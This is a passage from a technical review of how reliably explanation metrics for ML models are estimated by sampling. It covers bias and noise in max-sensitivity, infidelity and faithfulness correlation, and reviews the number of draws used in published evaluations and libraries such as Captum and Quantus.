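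The assumption that distances are at most 1 is harder to defend. Cosine distance, or one minus the cosine similarity, can be as large as 2 when attributions have negative entries, although Sengupta and colleagues write that it automatically stays within the limit. With a range of 2, Hoeffding's inequality requires four times as many draws, or 2,952 instead of 738. In the next appendix they report a drift of 3.87 for one gradient-based method under changes over time. Distances of at most 1 can't average 3.87, and $1 - \Delta$ would be a meaningless −2.87. The range must be at least 3.87, which multiplies the required number of draws by at least about 15.

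Independence is doubtful for the same variant of the index. Sengupta and colleagues extend the guarantee to scores that compare explanations at consecutive time steps, or at successive checkpoints of a model in training. Neighbouring time steps and checkpoints usually resemble each other, so 738 of them carry less information than 738 independent draws. The theorem's assumptions do hold for the variant that adds independent random noise to one input, provided the distance has a known upper limit. Even then, the guarantee covers only that input and does not address how much the index varies from one input to the next.

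## Which scores are biased as well as noisy when draws are few?

An average is unbiased at any number of draws, so even with three draws per run, its estimates centre on the target over many reruns. But with few draws, sampled max-sensitivity and infidelity with a fitted scaling factor are too low on average, and faithfulness correlation is slightly too close to zero. Noise in the attribution itself makes infidelity too high, regardless of how many draws the metric uses.

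### Sampled maxima

Sampled max-sensitivity is biased low because the largest of K sampled changes in an attribution can never exceed the true maximum. Averaging over reruns cannot remove this bias. The expected score rises with K, since an extra draw can raise the largest change found so far but never lower it.

In the toy model with a limit of 0.1 per feature, the true maximum is 0.37, but the estimate from uniform draws averages 0.27 with 10 draws, 0.31 with 50 and 0.33 with 200. Scoring the same attribution with 200 draws instead of 10 would typically make it look over 20% less stable. Published evaluations also differ in the number of draws. *NoiseGrad* (2021) used 10 draws and a radius of 0.2, whereas Yeh and colleagues used 50 draws and a radius of 0.1.

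The size of the bias depends on how rare the large changes are. If they occupy a share $p$ of the neighbourhood, all K draws miss them with probability $(1-p)^K$. For a share of 1%, this probability is 0.90 with 10 draws, 0.61 with 50 and 0.13 with 200, and it takes about 300 draws to have a 95% chance of hitting them at least once. Agreement between reruns does not rule out this bias, since most runs with 10 draws may give similar scores that are all far too low.

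With many features, the share can be much smaller than 1%. Suppose an attribution changes in proportion to the sum of the shifts in 784 pixels, each of which can shift by up to $r$ in either direction. In the worst case, every pixel shifts by $r$ in the same direction and the sum is $784r$. In a random draw, upward and downward shifts mostly cancel, and the sum has a standard deviation of about $16r$. The largest change among 10 draws then averages about 4% of the true maximum. With 200 draws it averages about 6%, and with 500,000 only about 10%.

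The maximum that defines max-sensitivity can be very hard to find by sampling, even though it is finite whenever the attributions are bounded. Yeh and colleagues write that sampling estimates max-sensitivity robustly, but they argue this by comparing it with the local Lipschitz constant, which is the largest change in the explanation per unit of distance moved. That ratio can be infinite if the explanation jumps. *Combination of Weak Learners eXplanations to Improve Random Forest eXplicability Robustness* (2024) found that it often diverges for SHAP on random forests, because a tiny shift in the input can send it down a different branch of a tree.

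One way to avoid the bias is to measure an average. The random-forest paper averages the ratio over nearby points, and *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a study of explanations in climate science, uses average sensitivity, the mean change in the attribution. A sampled mean is unbiased, and its random error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of draws. But it measures a different property, since an attribution that changes completely in 1% of the neighbourhood can have a low average sensitivity.

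### How Captum estimates max-sensitivity

Captum, a widely used explanation library for PyTorch, estimates max-sensitivity by plain random sampling. It computes the attribution of the original input, makes K copies of the input and adds independent uniform noise between −0.02 and 0.02 to every feature of each copy. It then reruns the explanation method on each copy and measures the distance between the new attribution and the original one. It divides these distances by the size of the original attribution and returns the largest result.

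*Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020) includes the division in its definition of the score. Dividing makes methods with different units comparable, but a small original attribution can then make the explanation look unstable. Captum takes 10 draws by default and Quantus, a library of explanation metrics, takes 200, so their default scores wouldn't be comparable even if the implementations were otherwise identical.

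A sampled maximum is certain not to exceed the true maximum only if the explanation method is deterministic. Suppose each run of LIME adds an independent error with standard deviation $s$ to each of $d$ attributions. The Euclidean distance between two runs on the same input is then about $s\sqrt{2d}$. With 100 features, $s = 0.05$ and an original attribution of length 1, this distance is about 0.7. Captum's sensitivity score would be at least roughly that large even if the noise-free attribution did not change. More draws make this worse because the maximum picks out the runs with the largest errors.

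Purely random explanations should therefore score very high, but Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) found the opposite in *Meta-evaluating stability measures*. They replaced the explanations with Gaussian noise and expected a score of 1.0, but max-sensitivity was 0.011 and average sensitivity was 0.010. They conclude that both metrics are unreliable and blame how the metrics define the neighbourhood.

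This explanation is hard to accept. If every nearby point received fresh noise with a standard deviation of 1, as described, even a single pixel would change by 1.1 on average, and a whole image would change by far more. No choice of neighbourhood could reduce that to 0.01. It seems more likely that some step in the set-up rescaled or reused the explanations. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against the formula, and it doesn't measure the bias from too few draws.

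### Searching for the maximum

An evaluator can search for the worst point instead of drawing points at random. *SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) does this with a genetic algorithm, which starts with 1,000 perturbed copies of the input and computes an attribution for each. Copies whose attributions have changed more are more likely to become parents of the next generation, which mixes the parents' features and adds random alterations. The algorithm suppresses copies that change the predicted class. Over 500 generations, it computes 500,000 attributions, and Huang and colleagues compared the result with that of 500,000 random draws. The figures are averages over 100 inputs per dataset (CelebA consists of photographs of faces).

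| Dataset | Max-sensitivity, random draws | Max-sensitivity, genetic search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 15.2 | 36.1 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 38.5 | 328.1 | 8.5 |
| CelebA | 11.3 | 192.2 | 17.0 |

If anything, the comparison understates the search's advantage, because the search maximised the mean squared change in the attribution rather than max-sensitivity itself. Extra draws would help little, since half a million of them found only a seventeenth of the change that the search found. The difference between 10 and 200 draws is therefore a minor part of the problem.

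Huang and colleagues also estimated how rare large changes are. They counted a change as large if the new attribution's correlation with the old one was below 0.4 and the predicted class stayed the same. For ordinarily trained models, such changes occupied about 2% of the neighbourhood on MNIST, 8 parts in a billion on CIFAR-10 and 4 parts in ten billion on CelebA. These are geometric means over 100 inputs, and individual inputs can differ enormously. The 1% in the earlier calculation is realistic for handwritten digits but far too high for photographs.

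A search still gives only a lower bound, and the remaining gap is unknown. If the search works better on one explanation method than on another, it can make the first look less stable even when it isn't. Searching also takes a lot of computation. With LIME, if each run queries the model 1,000 times, the search would need 500 million queries per input.

Searches that follow gradients usually need fewer steps, but they require the derivative of the attribution with respect to the input, and many explanation methods don't have a usable one. The gradient of a network built from ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through) is constant within each of many small regions and jumps at their borders. Its derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives the search no direction. Attackers get around this by replacing the ReLU with a smooth approximation, which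 Huang and colleagues consider a strong assumption. The search then runs on a slightly different model from the one being evaluated, so the evaluator should recompute the final change on the original.

An upper bound would show how much a search could have missed. *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (2023) derives one by treating the attribution as approximately linear around the input, so the bound can fail if the attribution curves or jumps within the neighbourhood. Yeh and colleagues prove a strict bound for the gradients of one family of smooth networks by multiplying the squared sizes of the weights in all the layers. Such products tend to be far too large to be useful for deep networks.

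### Extrapolating beyond the largest draw

Extreme-value theory can be used to estimate a maximum that no draw has reached. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used it in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* to estimate how steeply a model's output can change near an input. They note that we don't know how close the largest sampled value is to the true maximum.

Weng and colleagues' method, CLEVER, draws 500 batches of 1,024 points and records the steepest slope in each batch. Under certain conditions, the maxima of large batches follow one of three families of distributions. One of these, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper end, so CLEVER fits it to the 500 batch maxima and uses the fitted upper end to estimate the true maximum. An evaluator could do the same with changes in an attribution, but would need 512,000 runs of the explanation method per input.

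In statistical tests, the reverse Weibull distribution fitted the batch maxima well for nearly all images, but some estimates of the maximum slope were still too low. Weng and colleagues convert the maximum slope into a distance within which no change to the image should alter the prediction. For the Inception-v3 network, a known attack succeeded at a shorter distance than the one calculated for up to 25% of the images, compared with at most 4% for two other networks. Each success proves that the estimated slope was too low, although usually not by much.

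Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructs a case in which the error can be arbitrarily large. If every pixel is rounded to one of 255 levels before it reaches the model, the slope is zero almost everywhere, so random draws find no slope and the CLEVER score implies perfect robustness. Replacing each jump with a very short, steep ramp makes the function continuous, as the theory requires, but the draws still almost always miss the ramps. Goodfellow points out that CLEVER only estimates a bound, and in this case the user gets a good score with no warning that the estimate is wrong.

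*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that CLEVER uses many widely spread draws and the network's raw outputs, which avoids some common causes of vanishing slopes. This helps with accidental flat spots but not with rare regions. The fit extrapolates from the values the draws have found, and 512,000 draws will almost certainly miss a region that occupies a few parts in a billion. The same problem arises with attributions that jump, such as SHAP values for random forests. The fitted endpoint can also lie above the true maximum, so the evaluator loses the one guarantee that a plain sampled maximum provides for a deterministic method, which is that the estimate is never too high.

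### Faithfulness correlation

For faithfulness correlation, the main problem is noise. Let $r$ be the correlation over K random subsets. Its distribution is skewed when the true correlation is far from zero, because $r$ cannot exceed 1. Fisher's transformation,

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},$$

stretches the scale near the ends. On the new scale, the estimate is approximately Gaussian with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{K-3}$, whatever the true correlation. To get a 95% interval, one goes 1.96 standard errors up and down from $z$ and converts both ends back into correlations.

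| Observed correlation | K = 20 | K = 100 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.44 to 0.44 | −0.20 to 0.20 | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 to 0.77 | 0.34 to 0.63 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.55 to 0.92 | 0.72 to 0.86 | 0.78 to 0.82 |

With 20 subsets, an evaluator can barely distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from zero on a single input. Averaging over many inputs narrows the confidence interval.

Averaging a correlation score over inputs reduces its noise but not its bias. With $K$ random subsets per input, the expected value of the sample correlation $r$ is closer to zero than the true correlation $\rho$ by about $\rho(1-\rho^2)/(2K)$. For $\rho = 0.5$ and $K = 20$, this bias is 0.009, which is negligible next to the noise on one input. But averaging over 1,000 inputs with independent subsets reduces the noise to about 0.005, which is less than the bias. With 100 subsets per input, the bias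 falls to 0.002.

Fisher's approximation assumes that the K pairs of predicted and actual drops are independent and follow a bivariate Gaussian distribution. Independence is easy to satisfy. The pairs are independent as long as the evaluator draws each subset without regard to the others, even if some subsets share features.

The Gaussian assumption is more doubtful. It is plausible for the predicted drop if each subset contains many features and none dominates the sum. The actual drop depends on the model's output, which may barely change for most subsets but fall sharply when a subset removes something essential. If the predicted and actual drops tend to be far from their means on the same subsets, the noise can exceed the value from Fisher's formula even when their correlation is zero. The variance is then larger by a factor of about $E[a^2b^2]/(E[a^2]E[b^2])$, where $a$ and $b$ are the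 two drops measured from their means. A factor of 4 would double the margin at K = 100 from 0.20 to about 0.39.

Rare subsets are a problem here too. Quantus' *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics.ipynb* runs the score with 100 subsets of 224 features each. If the images have the usual 224 by 224 pixels, each subset contains 0.45% of them, and about 64% of the pixels never appear in any subset. If the model depended on one such pixel, the correlation would not reflect this, and the Fisher interval would not widen to account for it. Models rarely depend on a single pixel, but removing so few scattered pixels probably changes the output very little. Many correlations would then probably be near zero, where the margin is widest.

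### Infidelity with a fitted scaling factor

A method that ranks the features well but reports numbers twice too large gets a poor infidelity score. To avoid this, Yeh and colleagues rescaled each attribution optimally before scoring it. Captum has an option that does the same. Write $a_k$ for the predicted drop and $b_k$ for the actual drop in draw $k$. Captum multiplies the predicted drops by

$$\hat\beta = \frac{\sum_k a_k b_k}{\sum_k a_k^2},$$

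the factor that minimises the average squared error over the K draws. It then reports that same average as the infidelity.

The factor adapts to the accidents of the particular draws, so the score looks slightly too good. Let $\beta$ be the best factor for the whole distribution, and let the remaining errors $e_k = b_k - \beta a_k$ have an average square of $v$. Replacing $\beta$ with $\hat\beta$ lowers the sum of squared errors by

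$$\frac{\left(\sum_k a_k e_k\right)^2}{\sum_k a_k^2}.$$

If the size of the errors is unrelated to the predicted drop, this reduction averages $v$. The expected sum is therefore $(K-1)v$ instead of $Kv$, and the reported infidelity averages $v(K-1)/K$. That is 10% too low with 10 draws and 0.1% too low with 1,000. With a single draw, the reported infidelity is zero unless the predicted drop is zero, because one factor can match one number exactly.

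In the second run of the toy example, the predicted drops were 5, 1 and 6, and the actual drops were 3, 1 and 3. The best factor for these three draws is 0.55, which gives an infidelity of 0.12. The best factor for all seven possible perturbations is 0.68, which would give an infidelity of 0.48 on the same three draws, closer to the target of 0.54.

Multiplying the score by $K/(K-1)$ removes most of the bias. Statisticians apply the same correction to a variance when they estimate the mean from the same data. *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (Shen, Nowara et al., 2025) uses it for a score that measures how much a model's predictions vary when a molecule is rotated. The correction is only approximate for infidelity, because errors often grow with the predicted drop. In the toy model, the bias is about $1.2v/K$ for large $K$.

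Fitting the factor on separate draws would keep the score from being flatteringly low, but would make it too high by about $v$ divided by the number of draws used for fitting. Fitting on the same draws lowers the scores of all methods evaluated with the same K by roughly the same percentage, so this bias rarely affects a ranking within one evaluation. It matters when evaluators compare scores from different values of K.

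### Noise in the attribution

Suppose that one run of a random explanation method, such as LIME or KernelSHAP, returns $\phi + \varepsilon$, where $\phi$ is the average attribution over many runs and $\varepsilon$ is an error with mean zero that is independent of the metric's perturbations. Write $\Delta$ for the actual drop in output, $f(x) - f(x-I)$. The expected infidelity of one run is

$$E\left[(I^\top\phi + I^\top\varepsilon - \Delta)^2\right] = E\left[(I^\top\phi - \Delta)^2\right] + 2E\left[I^\top\varepsilon\,(I^\top\phi - \Delta)\right] + E\left[(I^\top\varepsilon)^2\right].$$

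The middle term is zero because $\varepsilon$ averages to zero for every fixed perturbation. The expected infidelity of the noisy attribution is therefore that of $\phi$ plus $E[(I^\top\varepsilon)^2]$, which is never negative.

In the toy model, let each of the three attributions have an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. A perturbation removes 12/7 features on average, so the penalty is $0.25 \times 12/7 = 0.43$ and the expected infidelity rises from 2 to 2.43. This is an average over runs of the explanation method, and a single run may score below 2 if its random errors offset the gradient's own errors.

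Using more metric draws gives a more precise estimate of the infidelity of the one attribution under evaluation, but that infidelity still includes the penalty from the attribution's errors. Averaging the attributions from M independent runs before scoring divides both the error variance and the penalty by M. With M = 10, the infidelity in the toy example would be 2.04.

The size of the penalty depends on how many samples the explanation method uses. For LIME, which fits a linear model, a standard result for least-squares regression gives a rough estimate. If the method fits $d$ attributions to $n$ perturbations from the same distribution that the metric uses, the penalty is about $vd/n$, where $v$ is the lowest infidelity that any attribution can reach. With 100 features and 1,000 samples, the penalty is about 10% of $v$. With 784 pixels and 1,000 samples, it would be at least 78%, though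 the approximation is poor when $d$ is this close to $n$. Yeh and colleagues used 20,000 samples to compute the attribution with the lowest infidelity, which suggests a penalty of about 4% on MNIST.

In one extreme case, they found that KernelSHAP produced only random noise on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, even after they had merged the pixels into two-by-two blocks. They left it out of the results. If they had scored it, the score would have measured the sampling budget and almost nothing about Shapley values.

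The formula doesn't hold if the evaluator scores LIME on the same perturbations that LIME used for its fit, because the errors then depend on those perturbations. The score is too good for the same reason as with the scaling factor, but the effect is about $d$ times as large because the fit has $d$ adjustable numbers instead of one. Averaging runs also doesn't remove systematic errors, such as the deliberate shrinkage towards zero in some regression methods. If all M runs use the same random background rows, the error from those rows remains too.

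A fitted scaling factor reduces the penalty for noise by shrinking a noisy attribution towards zero. The penalty has no upper limit without rescaling, but with it, even pure noise scores no worse in the long run than an attribution that gives every feature a value of zero.

Whether the penalty is an error depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A bank that shows each applicant the result of one LIME run should count the noise, since the applicant sees $\phi + \varepsilon$ and never $\phi$. Averaging 100 runs for the benchmark would mean scoring a better explanation than the one the bank provides. But a researcher who wants to know whether Shapley values are more faithful than integrated gradients is comparing the methods on $\phi$, so the penalty unfairly favours integrated gradients, which is deterministic.

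It is therefore fair to include this penalty in a score for "LIME with 1,000 samples", but misleading to include it in a score for "LIME" in general. An evaluator can estimate the penalty with one extra run of the explanation method. If $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ come from independent runs, half the average of $(I^\top\phi_1 - I^\top\phi_2)^2$ over the metric's perturbations estimates the penalty, and the only extra model queries are those of the second run. Subtracting this from the mean infidelity of the two runs estimates the infidelity of $\phi$ itself.

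## How many draws do published evaluations use, and how much noise remains?

The settings below range from 5 to 1,280 draws per input. Evaluators rarely choose the number to reach a target precision. It seems to depend mainly on how much computation each draw takes, which can differ a thousandfold between metrics.

### What a draw costs

An infidelity draw takes little compute. The evaluator already has the attribution and the output on the original input, so each perturbation needs one run of the model and a fast multiplication. The same is true of faithfulness correlation. Because the model's output on a perturbed input doesn't depend on the attribution, an evaluator comparing ten explanation methods can run the model once per perturbation and reuse the outputs for all ten.

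Each max-sensitivity draw requires a new explanation at the perturbed input, so the amount of computation depends on the explanation method. *The Directed Prediction Change* (Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2025) used 64 steps for integrated gradients and 1,024 samples for LIME on images. With these settings, ten sensitivity draws take 640 gradient computations for integrated gradients and 10,240 model runs for LIME. A single sensitivity draw for LIME takes more model runs than all 640 infidelity draws the paper used per image. The evaluator also can't reuse these computations for another explanation method.

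Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) report in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* that scoring one explanation method, Poly-CAM, on average sensitivity with ten draws took about 22 hours, with five parallel jobs on one graphics card. If the run covered all 2,000 of their images, that is about four seconds per new explanation. With 200 draws, the default in Quantus, the same run would take 18 days. They compared twelve methods on three metrics of this kind.

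In *TimeREISE*, Mercier, Dengel and Ahmed (2022) evaluated explanations of time-series classifiers using 1,000 draws per input for infidelity but 10 for sensitivity. They say sensitivity takes a great deal of computation, which is also why they scored only 100 inputs per dataset.

Sensitivity gets the fewest draws, which is a problem for max-sensitivity because a sampled maximum is biased as well as noisy when draws are few. Ten draws may be enough for average sensitivity. If the changes at nearby points have a standard deviation of 20% of their mean, the average of ten has a standard error of about 6%. Stassin and colleagues found that average and max-sensitivity ranked explanation methods almost identically, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 1.00, and suggest that the two metrics may be redundant. But ten random points would rarely include the extreme cases that distinguish a maximum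 from an average, so the agreement may partly result from using so few draws.

### Published settings

The table shows how many draws evaluations and software have used since Yeh and colleagues introduced infidelity with 1,000 draws and max-sensitivity with 50. The BEExAI entry comes from the *Metrics* page of its documentation. The most recent entry is from *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026), which compared LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation (replacing one feature at a time) on 32 datasets.

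| Evaluation or software | Metric | Draws per input, K | Inputs, N | Reason, where stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captum, default | Max-sensitivity | 10 | | |
| Quantus, default | Max-sensitivity | 200 | | |
| Quantus, tutorial | Faithfulness correlation | 100 | 20 | |
| Quantus, tutorial | Infidelity | 5 | 19 | |
| Quantus, tutorial | Max- and average sensitivity | 10 | 19 | |
| BEExAI | Faithfulness correlation | 20 | | Trade-off between computation time and quality |
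| Mercier and colleagues | Infidelity | 1,000 | 100 per dataset | |
| Mercier and colleagues | Sensitivity | 10 | 100 per dataset | Cost (given for N) |
| Stassin and colleagues | Three robustness metrics | 10 | 2,000 | Less computation |
| Crabbé and van der Schaar | Similarity after shuffling | 50 | 1,000 | Error bound and convergence plots |
| *VARSHAP* | Faithfulness correlation | 100 | Not stated | Earlier recommendations, then tuning |
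| *VARSHAP* | Three robustness metrics | 10 | Not stated | Earlier recommendations, then tuning |
| Iselborn and colleagues, images | Infidelity | 640 | 3,072 | Cost ruled out more |
| Iselborn and colleagues, tabular | Infidelity | 1,280 | About 1,660 | |
| Pereira and colleagues | Max- and average sensitivity | 20 | Up to 5 per class in each of two groups | |

Most of the stated reasons for choosing a number of draws concern computing time. Crabbé and van der Schaar offer a statistical argument, and Iselborn and colleagues treat 640 draws as the number needed for a reliable evaluation, based on an experiment described below. *VARSHAP* starts from earlier recommendations and then adjusts the metric settings to get "an appropriate distribution of scores", which took about 200 hours of processor time. The distribution of scores is a doubtful criterion for choosing a number of draws, because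 noise also spreads scores out.

Some evaluations omit the number of draws. For example, Kokhlikyan and colleagues report infidelity and max-sensitivity for six film reviews without giving this number, and the infidelity rounds to 0.00 for all six.

For small tabular datasets, an evaluator could sometimes test every subset of features instead of sampling them, with little extra computation. *VARSHAP* estimates faithfulness correlation on a wine dataset with 11 features, using 100 random subsets of six. Only 462 such subsets exist, so testing them all would take fewer than five times as many model runs and would remove the noise if the replacement value is fixed. BEExAI uses subsets containing 20% of the features by default. A dataset with ten features has 45 such subsets, and BEExAI samples 20.

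### The noise these settings leave

For infidelity, the Gaussian approximation gives a relative error of $\sqrt{2/K}$ on one input, which is 4.5% with 1,000 draws. Averaging over N inputs with independent draws reduces it to $\sqrt{2/(NK)}$ if all inputs have the same infidelity. If they don't, the inputs with the largest infidelity contribute most of the noise, and the relative error becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(1 + c^2)}{NK}},$$

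where $c$ is the coefficient of variation of the infidelity across inputs.

With 1,000 draws on each of 100 inputs, the error is at least 0.45% under this approximation. The six explanation methods that Mercier and colleagues compared differ by less than this on a dataset of fetal heart recordings, where their infidelity scores are all between 51.71 and 51.74, a range of 0.07%. Independent noise of 0.45% would scatter the scores more widely even if the attributions were identical. Either the methods shared their perturbations, or the squared prediction gap varied much less from draw to draw than it would if the gap were Gaussian. Mercier and colleagues conclude that the methods do not differ significantly on infidelity. They also average infidelity over 17 datasets, but this does little to reduce the noise because the heart recordings account for about 65% of the average.

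The Quantus tutorial notebook computes the faithfulness correlation of integrated gradients on 20 photographs, with 100 random subsets for each. The scores range from −0.22 to 0.22, with a standard deviation of 0.103. If the true correlation were zero on every photograph, the random choice of subsets alone would produce a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{99}$, or 0.101. The mean of the 20 scores is −0.02, less than one standard error from zero. The scores therefore provide no evidence that the attributions are more faithful on one photograph than on another, or that they are faithful at all.

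The notebook is a demonstration of the software and prints a warning that the score is likely to be sensitive to the number of runs, but an evaluator could easily copy its settings. Distinguishing a true correlation of 0.05 from zero on a single photograph would take about 1,500 subsets. Changing what each draw removes may be a more effective remedy. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, replaced patches of the image instead of scattered pixels. On 1,000 photographs, the faithfulness correlation of plain gradients for the ResNet-50 network averaged 0.24, which is clearly above zero. However, replacing patches changes the quantity being estimated, so this result is not a more precise estimate of the pixel-based correlation.

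Their results also put an upper limit on the noise, even without knowing K. If each image has its own draws, the run-to-run standard error of the average can't be much larger than the standard deviation across images divided by $\sqrt{N}$, because that standard deviation already includes the noise from the draws. For plain gradients, Satkiewicz and colleagues report a mean infidelity of 83.3 with a standard deviation of 68.2 across images. The limit is $68.2/\sqrt{1000} = 2.2$, or 2.6% of the score. For faithfulness correlation, with a standard deviation of 0.36, it is 0.011. The actual noise could be much smaller, since most of the spread may reflect real differences between images.

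### Two sensitivity scores that should agree

Published tables can accidentally include a rerun. Pereira and colleagues describe average and max-sensitivity as using the same perturbation process, with 20 draws. If both scores used the same 20 explanations, the largest change on an input would be at least the average change and at most 20 times the average, because the 20 changes are non-negative and add up to 20 times the average. Both limits still hold after averaging over inputs.

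The reported scores break both limits. For the most accurate group of models, on inputs that all models classified correctly, LIME has a mean max-sensitivity of 0.344, which is lower than its mean average sensitivity of 0.374. For another group, on inputs that all models got wrong, feature ablation has a mean max-sensitivity of 12.8, which is 48 times its mean average sensitivity of 0.268.

The two scores must therefore come from separate draws or from different settings. Separate draws could explain the result for feature ablation. The method is deterministic, but two of the three model types consist of decision trees, whose explanations can jump when the input barely changes. One set of 20 draws may include such a jump while another does not. For LIME, different settings seem more likely, because the largest of 20 changes should usually exceed the average of 20 others even when the draws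 are separate.

### Skin-lesion images scored 64 times

Iselborn and colleagues measured the noise in infidelity by repeating the draws with the model and attributions fixed. Their model classifies images of skin lesions as malignant or benign. They compared seven explanation methods, including LIME and integrated gradients, with two references that do not use the model: random numbers and an edge-detection filter. Each perturbation adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to a subset of the features.

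Iselborn and colleagues generated a pool of 640 perturbations and computed the model's output for each. They then computed the infidelity 64 times, each time using 20 perturbations selected from the pool, and did the same with 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640 perturbations. They used the standard deviation of the 64 results to estimate the noise at each number of draws. Many methods had several settings, and LIME had 1,536. For these methods, they averaged the standard deviations over the settings, so the result describes the noise of a typical setting.

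When they plotted each method's mean with a band of one standard deviation on either side, the bands overlapped strongly with each other and with the other methods' means. They conclude that it is difficult to tell methods or settings apart without many model runs, and they propose a deterministic metric instead.

Sixty-four repetitions are enough to estimate a standard deviation to within about 9%, so more repetitions would not have changed the results much. Using a single pool is a more serious limitation.

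### Why resampling from one pool understates the error

All the resamples come from the same 640 perturbations, so their results cluster around the pool's average. That average has its own random error, since a different pool would have given a different average. All 64 results share this error, so their spread doesn't reflect it.

If a resample never contains the same perturbation twice, the size of the missing part is easy to calculate. With $\sigma^2$ as the variance of a single squared error, the true variance of an average over K draws is $\sigma^2/K$, but the variance among the resamples is on average only

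$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{K} - \frac{1}{640}\right).$$

The missing part, $\sigma^2/640$, is the variance of the pool's own average. It is 3% of the true variance with 20 draws, half with 320 and all of it with 640. At 640 draws, every resample contains the whole pool, so all 64 results are identical and the band would have zero width even if 640 draws were far too few.

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, use the same correction where it is appropriate. The insertion score they estimate is the counterpart of the deletion score and tracks the model's output as the evaluator adds features in order of importance. Running the model after every added pixel takes too much computation during training, so they average over a random selection of steps. An image has a fixed number of steps, so an evaluator who uses all of them gets the exact score. The 640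 noise patterns in the skin-lesion experiment are only a sample from an unlimited number of possible patterns, so using all of them still leaves the error of a 640-draw estimate.

Iselborn and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure understates the noise because the resamples overlap. They do not say whether a resample could contain the same perturbation more than once. If it could, the procedure would be a bootstrap, a standard way to estimate a standard error, and the bands would be about the right width at every K, including 640. The results would still centre on the pool's average, though, and with or without repeats, the procedure cannot account for important perturbations so rare that the pool contains none.

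In either case, the experiment can't show that 640 draws are enough. A narrow band at 640 might only mean that the resamples are nearly the same, and comparing the results with the pool's average amounts to comparing the pool with itself.

### One image or the whole dataset?

The bands mean very different things depending on whether they describe the score of one image or the mean over all 3,072. Iselborn and colleagues do not say which they describe, or whether different images received the same perturbations. The Gaussian approximation gives the relative errors below. The third column assumes that resamples contain no repeats, and the last assumes that images have independent perturbations and similar infidelity.

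| Draws K | One image, $\sqrt{2/K}$ | One image, spread visible within the pool | Mean of 3,072 images, $\sqrt{2/(NK)}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 31.6% | 31.1% | 0.57% |
| 40 | 22.4% | 21.7% | 0.40% |
| 80 | 15.8% | 14.8% | 0.29% |
| 160 | 11.2% | 9.7% | 0.20% |
| 320 | 7.9% | 5.6% | 0.14% |
| 640 | 5.6% | 0% | 0.10% |

The scale of the published plot suggests that the bands describe single images. Its axis runs from about 0.0004 to 0.0008, and LIME's infidelity is about 0.00064 for InceptionV1, a convolutional network and the larger of the two image models. With 20 draws, the band for one image would extend from about 0.00044 to 0.00084, close to the range of the axis. The band for the mean over independently perturbed images would extend less than 0.000004 in either direction, too thin to see.

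Shared perturbations could make the dataset mean noisier, but probably not by enough to raise its error from 0.57% to 30%. If the prediction gaps on two images are Gaussian with correlation $\rho$, their squares have correlation $\rho^2$. For the mean over thousands of images to be nearly as noisy as a single image, the gaps would have to be almost perfectly correlated across images. This could happen with a linear model, which responds to a given noise pattern in much the same way on every image, but it is unlikely for InceptionV1, whose gradient changes from one image to the next. A handful of images with very high infidelity could also make the mean noisier, but the coefficient of variation across images would have to be around 50 to raise the error to 30%.

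The bands therefore most likely show the uncertainty for one image. If so, they are a good reason to be cautious about interpreting individual scores, but they greatly overstate the noise in the dataset averages that evaluators normally use to compare methods.

### LIME settings with nearly the same score

Even a precise average may not separate scores that are almost identical. On InceptionV1, the 1,536 LIME settings have infidelities between roughly 0.0006390 and 0.0006405, a range of about 0.2%, which is only about twice the 0.10% error of a dataset mean with 640 draws. On the linear image model, the range is about 0.6%. Iselborn and colleagues consider this narrow spread a problem given the noise.

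The definition of infidelity suggests why the scores are so close. Writing $\Delta$ for the actual drop in output, the infidelity of an attribution $\phi$ is

$$E[\Delta^2] - 2E[\Delta\, I^\top\phi] + E[(I^\top\phi)^2].$$

The first term doesn't depend on the attribution, and an all-zero attribution scores exactly $E[\Delta^2]$. Iselborn and colleagues found that the LIME settings with the worst infidelity were those where strong regularisation pushed all attributions close to zero. The highest infidelity in the range is therefore approximately $E[\Delta^2]$, and the best of the 1,536 settings improves on an all-zero attribution by only about 0.2%. Nearly all of the score, and probably most of its noise, comes from how much the perturbations change the model's output.

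If all settings use the same perturbations, they share most of this noise, and it cancels in the difference between two scores. That difference can then be reliable even if the two settings' bands overlap almost completely. If each setting gets its own perturbations, the noise doesn't cancel, and an error of 0.10% per score would make much of the ranking unreliable among settings whose scores span 0.2%.

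The ordinary standard error of each image's 640 squared errors would have estimated the noise more directly than the resamples did. A second run with new perturbations would also have worked. With 640 draws, each run of the metric took Iselborn and colleagues an average of 82 minutes on one A100 graphics card. They could have repeated it for a few settings, but repeating it for all 1,536 LIME settings would have taken almost three months.

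## How reproducible are benchmark scores for sparse autoencoders?

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a language model's internal activations as a few active units, called latents, and reconstructs the activations from them. An encoder determines which latents are active and how strongly, and a decoder gives each latent a direction to add to the reconstruction. Ideally, each latent corresponds to one concept, such as French text or the nursing profession. Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so evaluators must rely on indirect scores, as they do for attributions.

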